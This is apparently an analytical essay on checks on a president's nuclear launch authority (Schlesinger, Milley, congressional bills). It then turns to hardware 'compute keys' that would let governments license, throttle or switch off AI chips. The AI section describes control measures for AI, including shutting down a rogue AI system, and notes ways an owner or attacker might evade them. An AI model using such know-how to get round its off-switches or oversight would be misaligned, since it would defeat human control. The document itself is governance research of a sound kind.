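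Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president. Haig said no. Nixon had forced out the special prosecutor investigating Watergate four days earlier, and members of Congress were calling for his impeachment. Kissinger had spoken to Nixon that evening and thought he had never heard him so agitated. If they told Nixon now, Kissinger said, he "would just start charging around". Kissinger had already urged Haig on 6 October, the day the war began, to keep Nixon in Florida to avoid "any hysterical moves", according to the National Security Archive.

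The officials met in the White House Situation Room at about 10.40 p.m. None of them held elected office, and the vice presidency was vacant because Congress had not yet confirmed Ford. At 11.41 p.m. Moorer, still chairman, issued the order for DEFCON 3, the highest state of readiness since the Cuban missile crisis. Strategic Air Command readied more than a thousand aircraft. The group also moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam, put an airborne division on alert and approved a stern reply to Brezhnev in Nixon's name.

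Nixon learned what they had done the next morning and approved it. The day after that, he told reporters that he had ordered the alert himself. Schlesinger later remembered Haig leaving and returning during the meeting to report what the president had agreed to. The official historians conclude that either Haig was pretending or Schlesinger had misremembered, perhaps to preserve the fiction that Nixon was in charge. This is also a reason to be careful with Schlesinger's memories of 1974.

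The officials wrongly thought the Soviets had seen a crippled president and meant to take advantage of him. Kissinger suspected that hard-liners had forced Brezhnev to make the threat, but Brezhnev had added it himself as a bluff. The Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene, and its leaders barely understood Watergate. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to mobilise Soviet forces in response to the alert, but he chose to ignore it.

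Kissinger insisted in 2007 that the alert had not brought the countries close to nuclear war, and Schlesinger agreed (Office of the Historian, *Differences in Policy between Nixon and Ford Administrations*). That is probably a fair description of what they intended. But the alert stayed harmless partly because Brezhnev showed restraint, which they could not have been sure of. A worldwide alert also removes some of the delays that would slow a rash launch order, because more bombers are ready and crews are expecting instructions.

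Nixon might have done no better if officials had woken him. His boasts to the press two days later alarmed Kissinger so much that he asked Haig to call the Soviet ambassador in the president's name and explain that Nixon had not really meant what he said. Still, the officials kept the decision from Nixon because they distrusted his judgement, then made it themselves on mistaken assumptions and raised the risk of war.

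### Milley in January 2021

President Donald Trump had dismissed his secretary of defense, Mark Esper, and moved loyalists into senior Pentagon posts before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 8 January Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a letter that day, she wrote that they had discussed "available precautions" for preventing an unstable president from starting hostilities or ordering a nuclear strike. CBS News reported that Milley's spokesman said only that the general had answered her questions about the process of nuclear command authority.

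A more dramatic account appeared in September 2021 in *Peril*, a book by the reporters Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. They wrote that Milley told officers not to take orders for a nuclear strike from anyone "unless he was involved", as quoted by The Daily Wire. A defence official gave PBS NewsHour a milder version, in which Milley told the officers that he was part of the reporting process and that they should call him if the president gave any nuclear order. He had each of them confirm that they would. Sources in Congress also told PBS that when Pelosi called Trump crazy, Milley replied that he agreed with her "on everything".

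In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) gave Congress his own account of the call. He said he had told Pelosi that the president is the sole launch authority but "doesn't launch them alone", and had assured her several times that there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch. After the call he reviewed the procedures with the vice chairman, the watch officer from the Pentagon's command centre and other senior staff. He also informed the acting secretary of defense, Christopher Miller. He denied trying to change the process or put himself in the chain of command. *Milley defends calls to China amid concerns about Trump* (Martinez and Seyler, 2021) reported that he repeated the denial at a hearing on 28 September.

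General Mark Milley's assurance to Pelosi that there would be no illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch did not really answer her question. She was worried about an order from Trump, which would have been neither accidental nor unauthorised. Whether it was illegal would have depended on the circumstances, and someone would have had to decide that very quickly.

Milley had good reason to expect a call. Under a command plan that Trump had signed, messages between the president and the commanders of the forces go through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". Milley also listed the secretary of defense, the chairman and a lawyer among the main participants in the decision conference, and wrote that its purpose includes discussing whether the order is legal and proportionate. But "unless otherwise directed" lets a president bypass the chairman, and the missed conferences that Blair described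 suggest that the rule may not always be followed.

PBS described a routine quarterly meeting that was already scheduled, whereas Milley wrote that he convened a meeting after Pelosi's call, so there may have been two. It matters more whether he asked the officers to inform him of an order or told them not to act without him. The rules allowed him to ask to be informed, but the instruction in *Peril* would have added a condition that no rule contains. Most of the evidence suggests that he asked only to be informed, though much of it comes from Milley and Pentagon officials, who had good reason to prefer that version.

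Milley had also telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and again in January 2021. American officials believed China feared an attack. In the October call, Milley told Li that he would call him before any American attack. PBS's sources stressed that civilian leaders at the Pentagon also wanted to reassure China. But a promise of advance warning goes well beyond reassurance. If Milley had kept it in a real conflict, he would have revealed a decision that belonged to the president.

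### The claim of April 2026

In April 2026, during the crisis over Iran, retired CIA analyst Larry Johnson said on a podcast that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes at a White House meeting and that a senior military officer had resisted. Online posts named the officer as General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The White House told *Newsweek* that the claim was false, and the magazine found no evidence for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes*.

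The story also fits badly with the launch procedure. A chairman could argue with the president or ask the command centre to wait, but neither would block the president's access to the codes, which are on a card the president holds. Without better evidence, the claim does not count as another case of an official holding back a president.

### What an informal instruction can do

An instruction like Schlesinger's or Milley's has no legal force beyond the existing rules on nuclear weapons. An officer who delayed carrying out a lawful launch order until the secretary or chairman agreed would be disobeying the president, even if he had good reasons.

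The instruction therefore works only if subordinates follow it over the president's order when the two conflict. Someone at the command centre has to remember it and call the secretary or chairman before sending the launch message. That official has to be reachable and has to object. The officers then have to accept the objection over the word of a president who may still be on the line and who can dismiss the person objecting. If, for illustration, each of these three steps has an 80% chance, the order is stopped only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

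Informal intervention may also be too slow to stop a nuclear launch. Brown said that an order to troops would reach him in two minutes and that he could be in Schlesinger's office thirty seconds later. That is fast enough to stop a battalion of Marines, but today a launch order could already have reached the crews by then, unless the officer on duty deliberately waited.

Holloway was confident that the Joint Chiefs, with an average of 40 years' experience, would have found a way to do the right thing. Taylor thinks Nixon could have brought troops to Washington by firing Schlesinger, and that the chiefs would have gone along with it. No real order has tested the precautions, so nobody can say who is right, and the fact that nothing went wrong in August 1974 or January 2021 is not evidence that they worked.

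The best defence of such an instruction is that a delay might let a president calm down or allow the cabinet to act, and an hour's delay would do the country little harm if no attack is under way. Delay may also be more realistic than refusal. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Goldsmith and Bauer describe two ways subordinates might slow an unstable president, plain insubordination and refusal on legal grounds. Goldsmith seriously doubts that legal refusal would work under Trump, whose administration he thinks is organised to approve whatever the president decides.

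Delay is more dangerous when missiles are already on their way. A Soviet missile would have arrived in half an hour, and in that time an officer told to do nothing without Schlesinger's approval would have had to find him or break the instruction. Schlesinger had helped order the 1973 alert partly because he feared the Soviets would think Watergate had paralysed the American government. If they had learned the following summer that American forces might not obey the president, they would have had a better reason to think so.

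Critics usually object that these instructions weaken civilian control of the military. The objection applies more strongly to Milley than to Schlesinger, who was a civilian and came directly after the president in the chain of command for ordinary military orders. In 2021, Senator Marco Rubio called for Milley's dismissal, saying he had undermined the commander in chief. Alexander Vindman, an Army officer who had testified against Trump at his first impeachment, said Milley should resign for breaking the chain of command. If a general may decide that a president's orders need his approval, another general could do the same when a sane president wants to end a war the military would like to continue.

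Milley replied that he had only restated the existing procedure, and Schlesinger defended himself in much the same way. If that is true, they did little to weaken civilian control, but also little to stop a president who was determined to launch. An instruction could stop such a president only if officers obeyed it instead of his order, and the public would have no say in who gave it or when it applied. Ford became commander in chief on 9 August 1974 and learned of Schlesinger's instruction from the newspapers about two weeks later.

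## Unlawful orders and proposals for a required second approval

American officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, even when the order comes from the president or involves nuclear weapons. The duty to refuse unlawful orders is the only check on a president's launch order that already has the force of law, which informal instructions such as Schlesinger's lack.

An officer who refuses an order has to be right that it is unlawful, however. Knight-Boyle notes that disobeying a lawful order can bring a dishonourable discharge and up to five years' confinement in peacetime, and the death penalty in wartime. Peter Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017 that the military presumes an order from the proper authority to be legal. Both training and self-interest therefore encourage an officer in doubt to obey.

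### The tests of a lawful order

General Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told the same hearing that an order has to pass two tests. It must come from someone with the authority to give it, which the president's codes establish for a nuclear order. It must also comply with the law of armed conflict, which has three main principles:

- Necessity: the attack must serve a legitimate military purpose.
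- Distinction: attackers must aim at military targets, not at civilians.
- Proportionality: the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain.

These principles do not rule out nuclear weapons. American policy has long held that nuclear weapons are not illegal in themselves, though particular uses can be. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, provided someone could show the lawyers that it would. That proof would depend on a forecast of what Russia was about to do, and the officer judging the order would probably get the forecast from the same people who wanted the strike.

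Another legal question is whether the president may start the war at all. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official under Barack Obama, told the senators that a president can respond alone to an attack or an imminent one, but would need authorisation from Congress to start a war with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Kehler agreed that officers would have to consider this, but Feaver thought they might find enough authority in the president's powers as commander in chief. For North Korea, Feaver added, lawyers might also cite old United Nations resolutions, since the Korean War ended only in an armistice.

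### Who could refuse in time

Launch crews depend on their superiors to settle legal doubts. Kehler spent much of his early career in a missile control centre, where he had no way to know whether a target was lawful. McKeon said the system was meant to keep a 23-year-old lieutenant from having to make that judgment.

That leaves the officers at the command centre and probably the head of Strategic Command, as Knight-Boyle points out, and they are not lawyers. If the centre sends the order to everyone at once, as Blair says it does, only the people on duty there can stop it. Lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options. Kehler wrote to the committee afterwards that more legal discussion "would be appropriate" if the real situation differed completely from those the planners had considered, but he did not say that any rule requires it.

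Senator Todd Young asked whether an officer should consider an order unlawful only if no reasonable person could think it lawful, or whether less doubt would be enough. McKeon said he knew of no strict standard, and Kehler said he could not describe one off the top of his head.

Senator Ron Johnson asked Kehler what would follow a refusal. Kehler said he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. McKeon told Young that the president could tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to comply and, if that failed, could replace either of them, though the country would then have "a real constitutional crisis."

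McKeon was describing the ordinary chain of command, which by statute runs through the secretary of defense "unless otherwise directed by the President". If William Perry is right that the secretary is not in the nuclear chain of command, the president would have one fewer person to replace.

Senator Cory Booker later asked for cases from the past 50 years in which American officers had refused an unlawful order. Kehler replied that he knew of none in which officers had intentionally received one, because lawyers and commanders had resolved problems beforehand. This may show that legal review works well, but it also means that he could offer no example of a senior commander refusing a president. McKeon gave the closest example at the hearing, describing a commander who foresaw a doubtful non-nuclear order and began questioning the Pentagon's lawyers months in advance. Having months to prepare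 put that commander in a much better position than a colonel who receives an order from the president by phone.

The senators disagreed about whether refusal was desirable. Marco Rubio did not want "bunker lawyers" disobeying any order they disliked. Ed Markey objected that the president had more or less hired the officers who were supposed to resist. The Senate does confirm the head of Strategic Command, but it has no say in whether that officer keeps the job.

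### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training for missile duty. He asked his instructor after class, out of the other students' hearing, how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he had assumed that there were "checks and balances" to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force discharged him for pressing the question.

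The journalist Ron Rosenbaum writes in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) that Hering's question has no good answer. The Air Force had a reason for not wanting crews to ask it, since a crew that waits to be persuaded might fail to launch after a real attack. Kehler's testimony 44 years later amounts to a reply that crews can trust an order because their superiors have checked it.

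That reply covers only part of what Hering asked. His superiors can check whether an order is lawful, but their tests do not cover the president's sanity. In a war that Congress has declared, a delusional president could choose a prepared option against military targets without breaking any rule. The constitutional remedy is the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that a president is unable to serve. But a missile crew could be turning its keys within minutes, possibly before they had agreed.

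### Lawyers who work for the president

An officer who doubts an order will ask a lawyer, and the most senior lawyers in the executive branch answer to the president. Jack Goldsmith, writing in Executive Functions early in the 2026 war with Iran, expected them to approve whatever Donald Trump decided. He pointed to the administration's strikes on boats in its campaign against drug cartels. Trump had determined that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels, a determination Goldsmith considers legally dubious. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which Goldsmith once headed, relied on it without question and upheld the strikes.

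A nuclear order could win approval in the same way. Official policy reserves nuclear weapons for extreme circumstances in which the vital interests of the United States or its allies are at stake. Goldsmith notes that Trump's report to Congress on the Iran strikes had already used similar language. Kehler also said he would first ask about the circumstances, so a president whose lawyers accept his description of events is much closer to passing the test. Goldsmith does not think the case would be close on the merits, and writes that most international lawyers would consider most, if not all, nuclear use in the Iran war illegal.

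Kehler agreed at the hearing that a commander would have to make his own judgement even if the White House said an order was legal, and commanders have their own legal advisers. Goldsmith's example is about civilian lawyers, so it is only indirect evidence of what a four-star general would do. But the armed forces carried out the boat strikes, which suggests that a favourable legal opinion from senior officials has considerable influence on the military.

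### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want a check that depends less on one officer's reading of the law. The Congressional Research Service lists six bills from the 2025–2026 Congress, two of which are companions to others. None has become law, and all will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

| Bill | What would have to happen before a first strike | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
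| S. 192 and H.R. 669 (Markey and Lieu) | Congress declares war and expressly authorises the strike | Referred to committees, January 2025 |
| H.R. 3564 (Peters) | The secretary of defense certifies to congressional leaders that the strike is valid and legal | Introduced, May 2025 |
| H.R. 8902 | The secretary of defense notifies Congress, unless it has declared war | Introduced |
| H.R. 2603 and S. 1219 | No approval would be enough, because no-first-use would be national policy | Introduced |

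BillTrack50 (2025) shows no action on S. 192 after its referral to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 22 January 2025. H.R. 669 was referred to two House committees, and WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) shows no later action. Markey also drafted an amendment to add the first-use restriction to the defence bill for fiscal 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2025).

### A vote of Congress

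Markey's Senate bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would forbid spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War. An authorisation short of a declaration of war, like the one George W. Bush obtained in 2002 before invading Iraq, would not be enough.

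Both chambers of Congress would need at least hours, and more likely days, to decide. That delay is tolerable if nobody is attacking, but an open debate would warn the enemy, which might hide its weapons or use them. Knight-Boyle objects that the bill does not account for a war already under way in which the president thinks nuclear use is necessary, or for presidents' habit of using force without asking Congress.

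The bill defines a first strike as any nuclear attack made before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or certain allies. Arguably, missiles still in the air do not yet count as a strike, so the president could not launch on warning, although Markey said at the hearing that a president should be able to respond to an imminent attack. The definition also relies on two people whom the president appoints, and the ban would not apply if they confirmed an attack that had not happened.

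The bill's main merit is that it would be easy to apply. A colonel at the Pentagon's command centre cannot work out in a few minutes whether a strike is proportionate, but would know whether Congress had declared war. The bill adds no lock to the weapons, so it would still depend on the colonel refusing to carry out the order. Oddly, its findings describe officers as having to carry out the president's order and do not mention their duty to refuse an unlawful one.

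### Certificates from the cabinet

Five days after the 2017 hearing, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed a faster alternative in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*. The secretary of defense would certify that an order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do this. The requirement would not apply if an enemy was attacking.

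Betts and Waxman, both professors at Columbia University, wanted to keep officers from carrying out a strike that a president had ordered without proper advice, and from refusing to carry out a justified one. Certificates would give officers solid legal grounds for resisting an order that lacked them and a reason to trust one that had them. The certificates would also make it harder for a hacker or a deranged aide to insert a false order.

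*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) objects that the existing system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That is a fair reason for caution, but no president in that time is known to have given the kind of order that Betts and Waxman had in mind, so the record does not show how the system would handle one.

Knight-Boyle doubts that officials could quickly agree on what counts as an enemy attack, and a dispute about that could cause delay. She also thinks it would be undemocratic to give unelected officials what would amount to a veto over an elected president.

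The proposal's worst weakness is that the president can dismiss both certifiers. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. A president would still need some time to find a willing replacement, and the dismissals would alert everyone else, but a certificate from the replacement would make the order look more lawful than it would under the present system. Goldsmith's argument also damages this proposal more than it damages the duty to refuse, because the certificate of legality would come from the department that accepted Trump's account of the cartels.

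Representative Scott Peters's bill, H.R. 8902, would require the secretary of defense, but not the attorney general, to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal. According to Peters's office, the bill makes exceptions for defending the country or its allies from nuclear attack. The leaders would be notified before the strike, which would give members of Congress a chance to protest but no vote.

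### Officials the president cannot dismiss

At the 2017 hearing, Senator Tom Udall asked why a first strike should not also require the vice president's agreement. A vice president has won a national election and cannot be dismissed by the president, so two of the objections to cabinet certificates do not apply. McKeon thought it unwise to dilute the president's authority in this way, and Feaver and Kehler broadly agreed.

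*Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, recommends requiring the president, the vice president and the secretary of defense all to agree. It argues that consultation alone would not constrain a president enough. The secretary adds little independence, but the vice president could block a strike even if the president replaced the secretary.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2019) proposes requiring consent to a launch from officials in the presidential line of succession. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks these officials and can reach them at a moment's notice, so the government could use the same system to ask for their consent. The president cannot dismiss the first three people in the line, who are the vice president, the Speaker of the House, and the president pro tempore of the Senate. Getting their consent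 would take minutes, while a vote of Congress might take days. But it would also give individual legislators a share in a military command, which is harder to defend constitutionally than a vote by both houses.

Knight-Boyle's practical objection is that the second person might be dead, out of reach or unable to agree with the president. The size of this risk depends on how many officials must consent. Suppose that two officials each have a 10% chance of being unreachable, independently of each other. If both must consent, the president cannot get an answer 19% of the time. If either one is enough, the figure falls to 1%, but the president has to persuade only one of them. A delay while someone finds the vice president is a modest drawback for a first strike but would be a serious one during an attack, which is why most of these proposals exempt retaliation.

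War on the Rocks reports that many nuclear-armed countries give a defence minister or the head of the general staff an important role in launch decisions, although the details are often unclear, including whether these officials could refuse approval.

### Giving up first use, or slowing it down

Under a no-first-use policy, no combination of officials could approve a first strike. Senator Jeff Merkley argued that such a promise might also make other countries less likely to mistake a false alarm for an American attack. During a false alarm in 1995, Russian President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase after Norway launched a research rocket.

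Every administration has declined to make the promise. All three witnesses told Rubio that it was still useful to leave enemies unsure when the United States would use nuclear weapons. Rubio's example was the 1991 Gulf War, when such doubts may have helped keep Saddam Hussein from using chemical or biological weapons. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, adds that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to keep the option of answering other kinds of devastating attack with nuclear weapons. If they lost confidence in that option, they might build nuclear weapons of their own.

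This is the strongest form of the deterrence objection, and it applies to all the proposals to some degree, because each makes a first strike less likely. The objection is much weaker when it comes to deterring nuclear attacks on the United States, since a president could still retaliate. A declared policy would be a weak restraint if the president could revoke it. A law that made first use illegal would be stronger, though it too would rely on officers to refuse an order that violated it.

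William Perry and Tom Collina would instead take land-based missiles off alert and give up launching them on warning. Their main aim is to prevent a launch based on a false alarm, but the change would also slow down a reckless president, who would no longer have the weapons that can launch within minutes. Weaver objects that the guidance systems of Minuteman missiles often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that in a crisis each side might race to put its missiles back on alert and strike before the other had finished. Feaver would rather use missile defences and better communications to give a president more time to decide, but these would not hinder one who wanted to strike.

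### The commander-in-chief objection

Opponents of the bills cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while supporters cite Congress's constitutional powers to declare war and regulate the armed forces. How well each argument applies varies by proposal.

McKeon testified that he believed a president who wanted to start a nuclear war needed permission from Congress, which is the principle behind Markey's bill. But he had tried and failed to find a principled way to constrain the commander in chief within the executive branch, which is what a second signature would do. The case for Markey's bill is therefore strongest in peacetime. Once Congress has declared war, the choice of weapons looks more like command of the forces, so requiring separate permission for a nuclear strike is harder to justify.

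Betts and Waxman reply that certificates would help ensure that officers carry out the president's real and lawful commands. They also think that leaving legality to the attorney general would spare Congress from defining when a president may act alone. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues that Congress can constitutionally set rules for nuclear use and should require deliberation by statute. Congress has regulated the weapons before, most notably in 1946, when it gave them to a civilian agency but let the president order their release.

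A president could declare the statute unconstitutional, and the attorney general could agree. No court could settle the dispute before the officer at the command centre had to act. The officer would have to choose between an act of Congress and a formal legal opinion, though he would have much better grounds for refusing the order than he has now.

### Public unease and the votes for reform

In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. El Baz reports in *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* that this included 73% of Republicans, 65% of independents and 48% of Democrats. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president at the time, and El Baz suggests that Democrats might be the more uncomfortable party under a Republican. If so, part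 of the unease is about who is president rather than the policy itself, and support for reform will tend to be weakest in the party that holds the White House.

The public wanted Congress to share influence over nuclear policy with the president and military leaders. When the pollsters asked who should have a great deal or a fair amount of influence, 77% named military leaders, 71% the president and 70% Congress. Military leaders ranked highest, although Truman had reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself largely to keep it from them.

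The experts have not pressed for legislation either. Kehler and McKeon recommended no change to the decision process in 2017, and Feaver was wary of unintended effects, though he thought some proposals deserved study. Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterwards that he did "not see a legislative solution today", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* answers no, but accepts that few rules exist to certify that a nuclear attack is justified.

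Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons as long as they exist, because every alternative she examined has serious drawbacks. But several of those drawbacks, especially delay, matter much less when the president is starting the war.

Unlike a directive, a statute would bind later presidents, but the president whose power it limited could veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. S. 192 has seven sponsors, none of them Republican.

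## How a government-held key to AI computing power would work

A compute key would apply a second-approval requirement to the chips that train and run advanced AI. Training or running such a system would be legally and physically impossible without government approval, so nobody would have to recognise a bad order and refuse it.

Such proposals focus on compute because data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control, since people can copy them at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A government can keep chips from a buyer, and officials can measure how much computing the chips do. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips. In 2022 AI data-centre chips made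 up roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a key could leave phones, laptops and nearly all other computing unaffected.

These advantages shrink over time. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. A compute key would therefore work best on the largest projects and do little against someone who already had a capable model and a modest number of unregulated chips.

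### Law, electricity and chips

The simplest key is a legal licence that a company would need before it trained or ran a large model. Existing law mostly doesn't require one. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a 2023 American executive order required reports on large training runs until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Neither made developers wait for approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that such rules rely on companies' own figures, because the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check them.

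A government could enforce a licensing law through cloud companies, which rent out large numbers of chips and already suspend customers who break their rules. It could forbid these companies to serve anyone without a licence. The ban would not apply to organisations that use their own chips, and a customer refused in one country might find a provider in another.

A government could instead try to control a data centre's electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI system quickly. If the company did not act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. They might not know which buildings the system was running in, and cutting the power might not stop it. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after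 they lost their grid connection.

Cutting a data centre's network connection would shut out customers and remote operators, but the chips could go on computing, so a training run might continue. Another proposal would limit each chip's connections to chips outside an authorised group to less than one gigabyte a second, so that nobody could combine them into a large cluster. Such a limit is becoming less useful as developers learn to train over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

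The third form of key is built into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that works like a temporary password. It unlocks a set amount of computing, and when that runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. Much of the early interest came from export control, because a smuggled chip would become useless when its licence ran out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using the same method as a "pause button" for governments or an international body. They could then halt large AI projects years after the chips were sold, when the sale no longer gave anyone control over them.

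### From request to expiry

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all data going in or out. Breaking the seal would wipe the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could require an unexpired licence for all use of the AI chip, or only for certain work, such as a very large training run.

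*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the clearest account of the steps for a similar licence. In this design, thousands of small security circuits across the chip, rather than one separate processor, check the licence.

1. A security circuit generates a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner sends the number to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser decides whether to approve the request. A regulator might first want the developer to pass an audit, for example.
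3. If the answer is yes, the authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the chip. If the signature is genuine, the circuit adds a set amount to its stored allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's work, and the chip is useless until the owner gets a new licence.

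The public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so an owner who took the chip apart would not learn how to forge a licence. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. To bypass the system, an attacker would have to disable most of the security circuits without damaging the rest of the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022.

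The important decision happens in the second step, outside the chip. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved the request, but not that the approval was wise or lawful, just as a president's codes prove only who gave a launch order. The chip also cannot detect its user's intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

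How quickly a refusal takes effect depends on how long each licence lasts. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design, with a sample licence for 10^15 clock cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second. If the authoriser stopped issuing licences when the chips in a data centre were at different points in their current ones, about half the chips would stop within three days and the rest over the next three.

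Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but a broken network connection could then stop them by accident. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore communications or, in an emergency, carry the licences in by hand. Owners who expected a refusal might stockpile licences. Before issuing more, a regulator using the 2024 design could require proof that a chip had used up its old ones.

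### What exists in 2026

The chip licence is still a design. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms. It rated cloud access controls, export controls and reporting rules as ready for use, and off-switches built into chips as still needing research and development. It gave approval by several parties the lowest rating, speculative, because nobody had built a prototype.

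Some of the parts already exist. The H100 runs firmware, its built-in control software, only if the manufacturer has signed it, and it blocks a return to older versions. Petrie therefore argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add a basic licence to existing chips within a year. Physical attacks could defeat this version but would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

Stronger protection would take much longer. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI. If manufacturers had begun when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033. The report's target is large-scale deployment by 2027,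 which only firmware or parts added to existing chips could plausibly meet.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated circuits that slow an AI chip by restricting its access to its own memory. Cutting some memory resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. An authoriser could use such a throttle to respond to a suspicion without shutting everything down, but it has run only in simulation.

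The nearest American legislation, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether anyone had diverted them to a forbidden destination. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill in mid-November. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A chip that reports its location can still run without permission, so the act would not create a compute key. However, it could supply information that an authoriser would want before signing a licence.

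### Several keyholders

A single authoriser could misuse the key or have it stolen. The usual remedy is threshold approval, a rule that at least *k* of *n* keyholders must approve before the chips will run. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that could be signed by any one of several governments, by a majority of them, or only by all of them together.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a possible system in which keyholders cast digital "votes" and "vetoes" on large training runs. The keyholders might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper cites the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent for requiring several authorised people, but that requirement comes from the separate two-person rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares its system to the two-person rule. The Thor missiles are a closer precedent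 for keys held in different countries, because their keyholders answered to different governments.

A simple calculation shows how much protection a threshold could give. Suppose a leader wants a licence that the keyholders ought to refuse. There are five of them, three must approve, and each has a 0.3 probability of yielding to the leader, independently of the others. The leader succeeds if three, four or five yield:

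10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 ≈ 0.16

The leader therefore gets the licence about 16% of the time, compared with 30% if there were only one keyholder.

However, the keyholders may not be independent. For instance, they might all owe their jobs to the same person. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a single cause makes all five side with the leader, and that otherwise they decide as before. The leader's chance of success is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16, or about 33%.

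Adding keyholders does little about the shared cause. With nine keyholders and five approvals needed, the leader would succeed about 10% of the time if the keyholders were independent, but 28% of the time with the shared cause. Raising the threshold also does little about it, and makes approvals easier to block. If *k* of *n* keyholders must approve, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can prevent approval. A leader might want to block approval to shut down a rival's computing. The table's figures are based on the assumption that each keyholder is as likely to yield to a demand for refusal as to a demand for approval.

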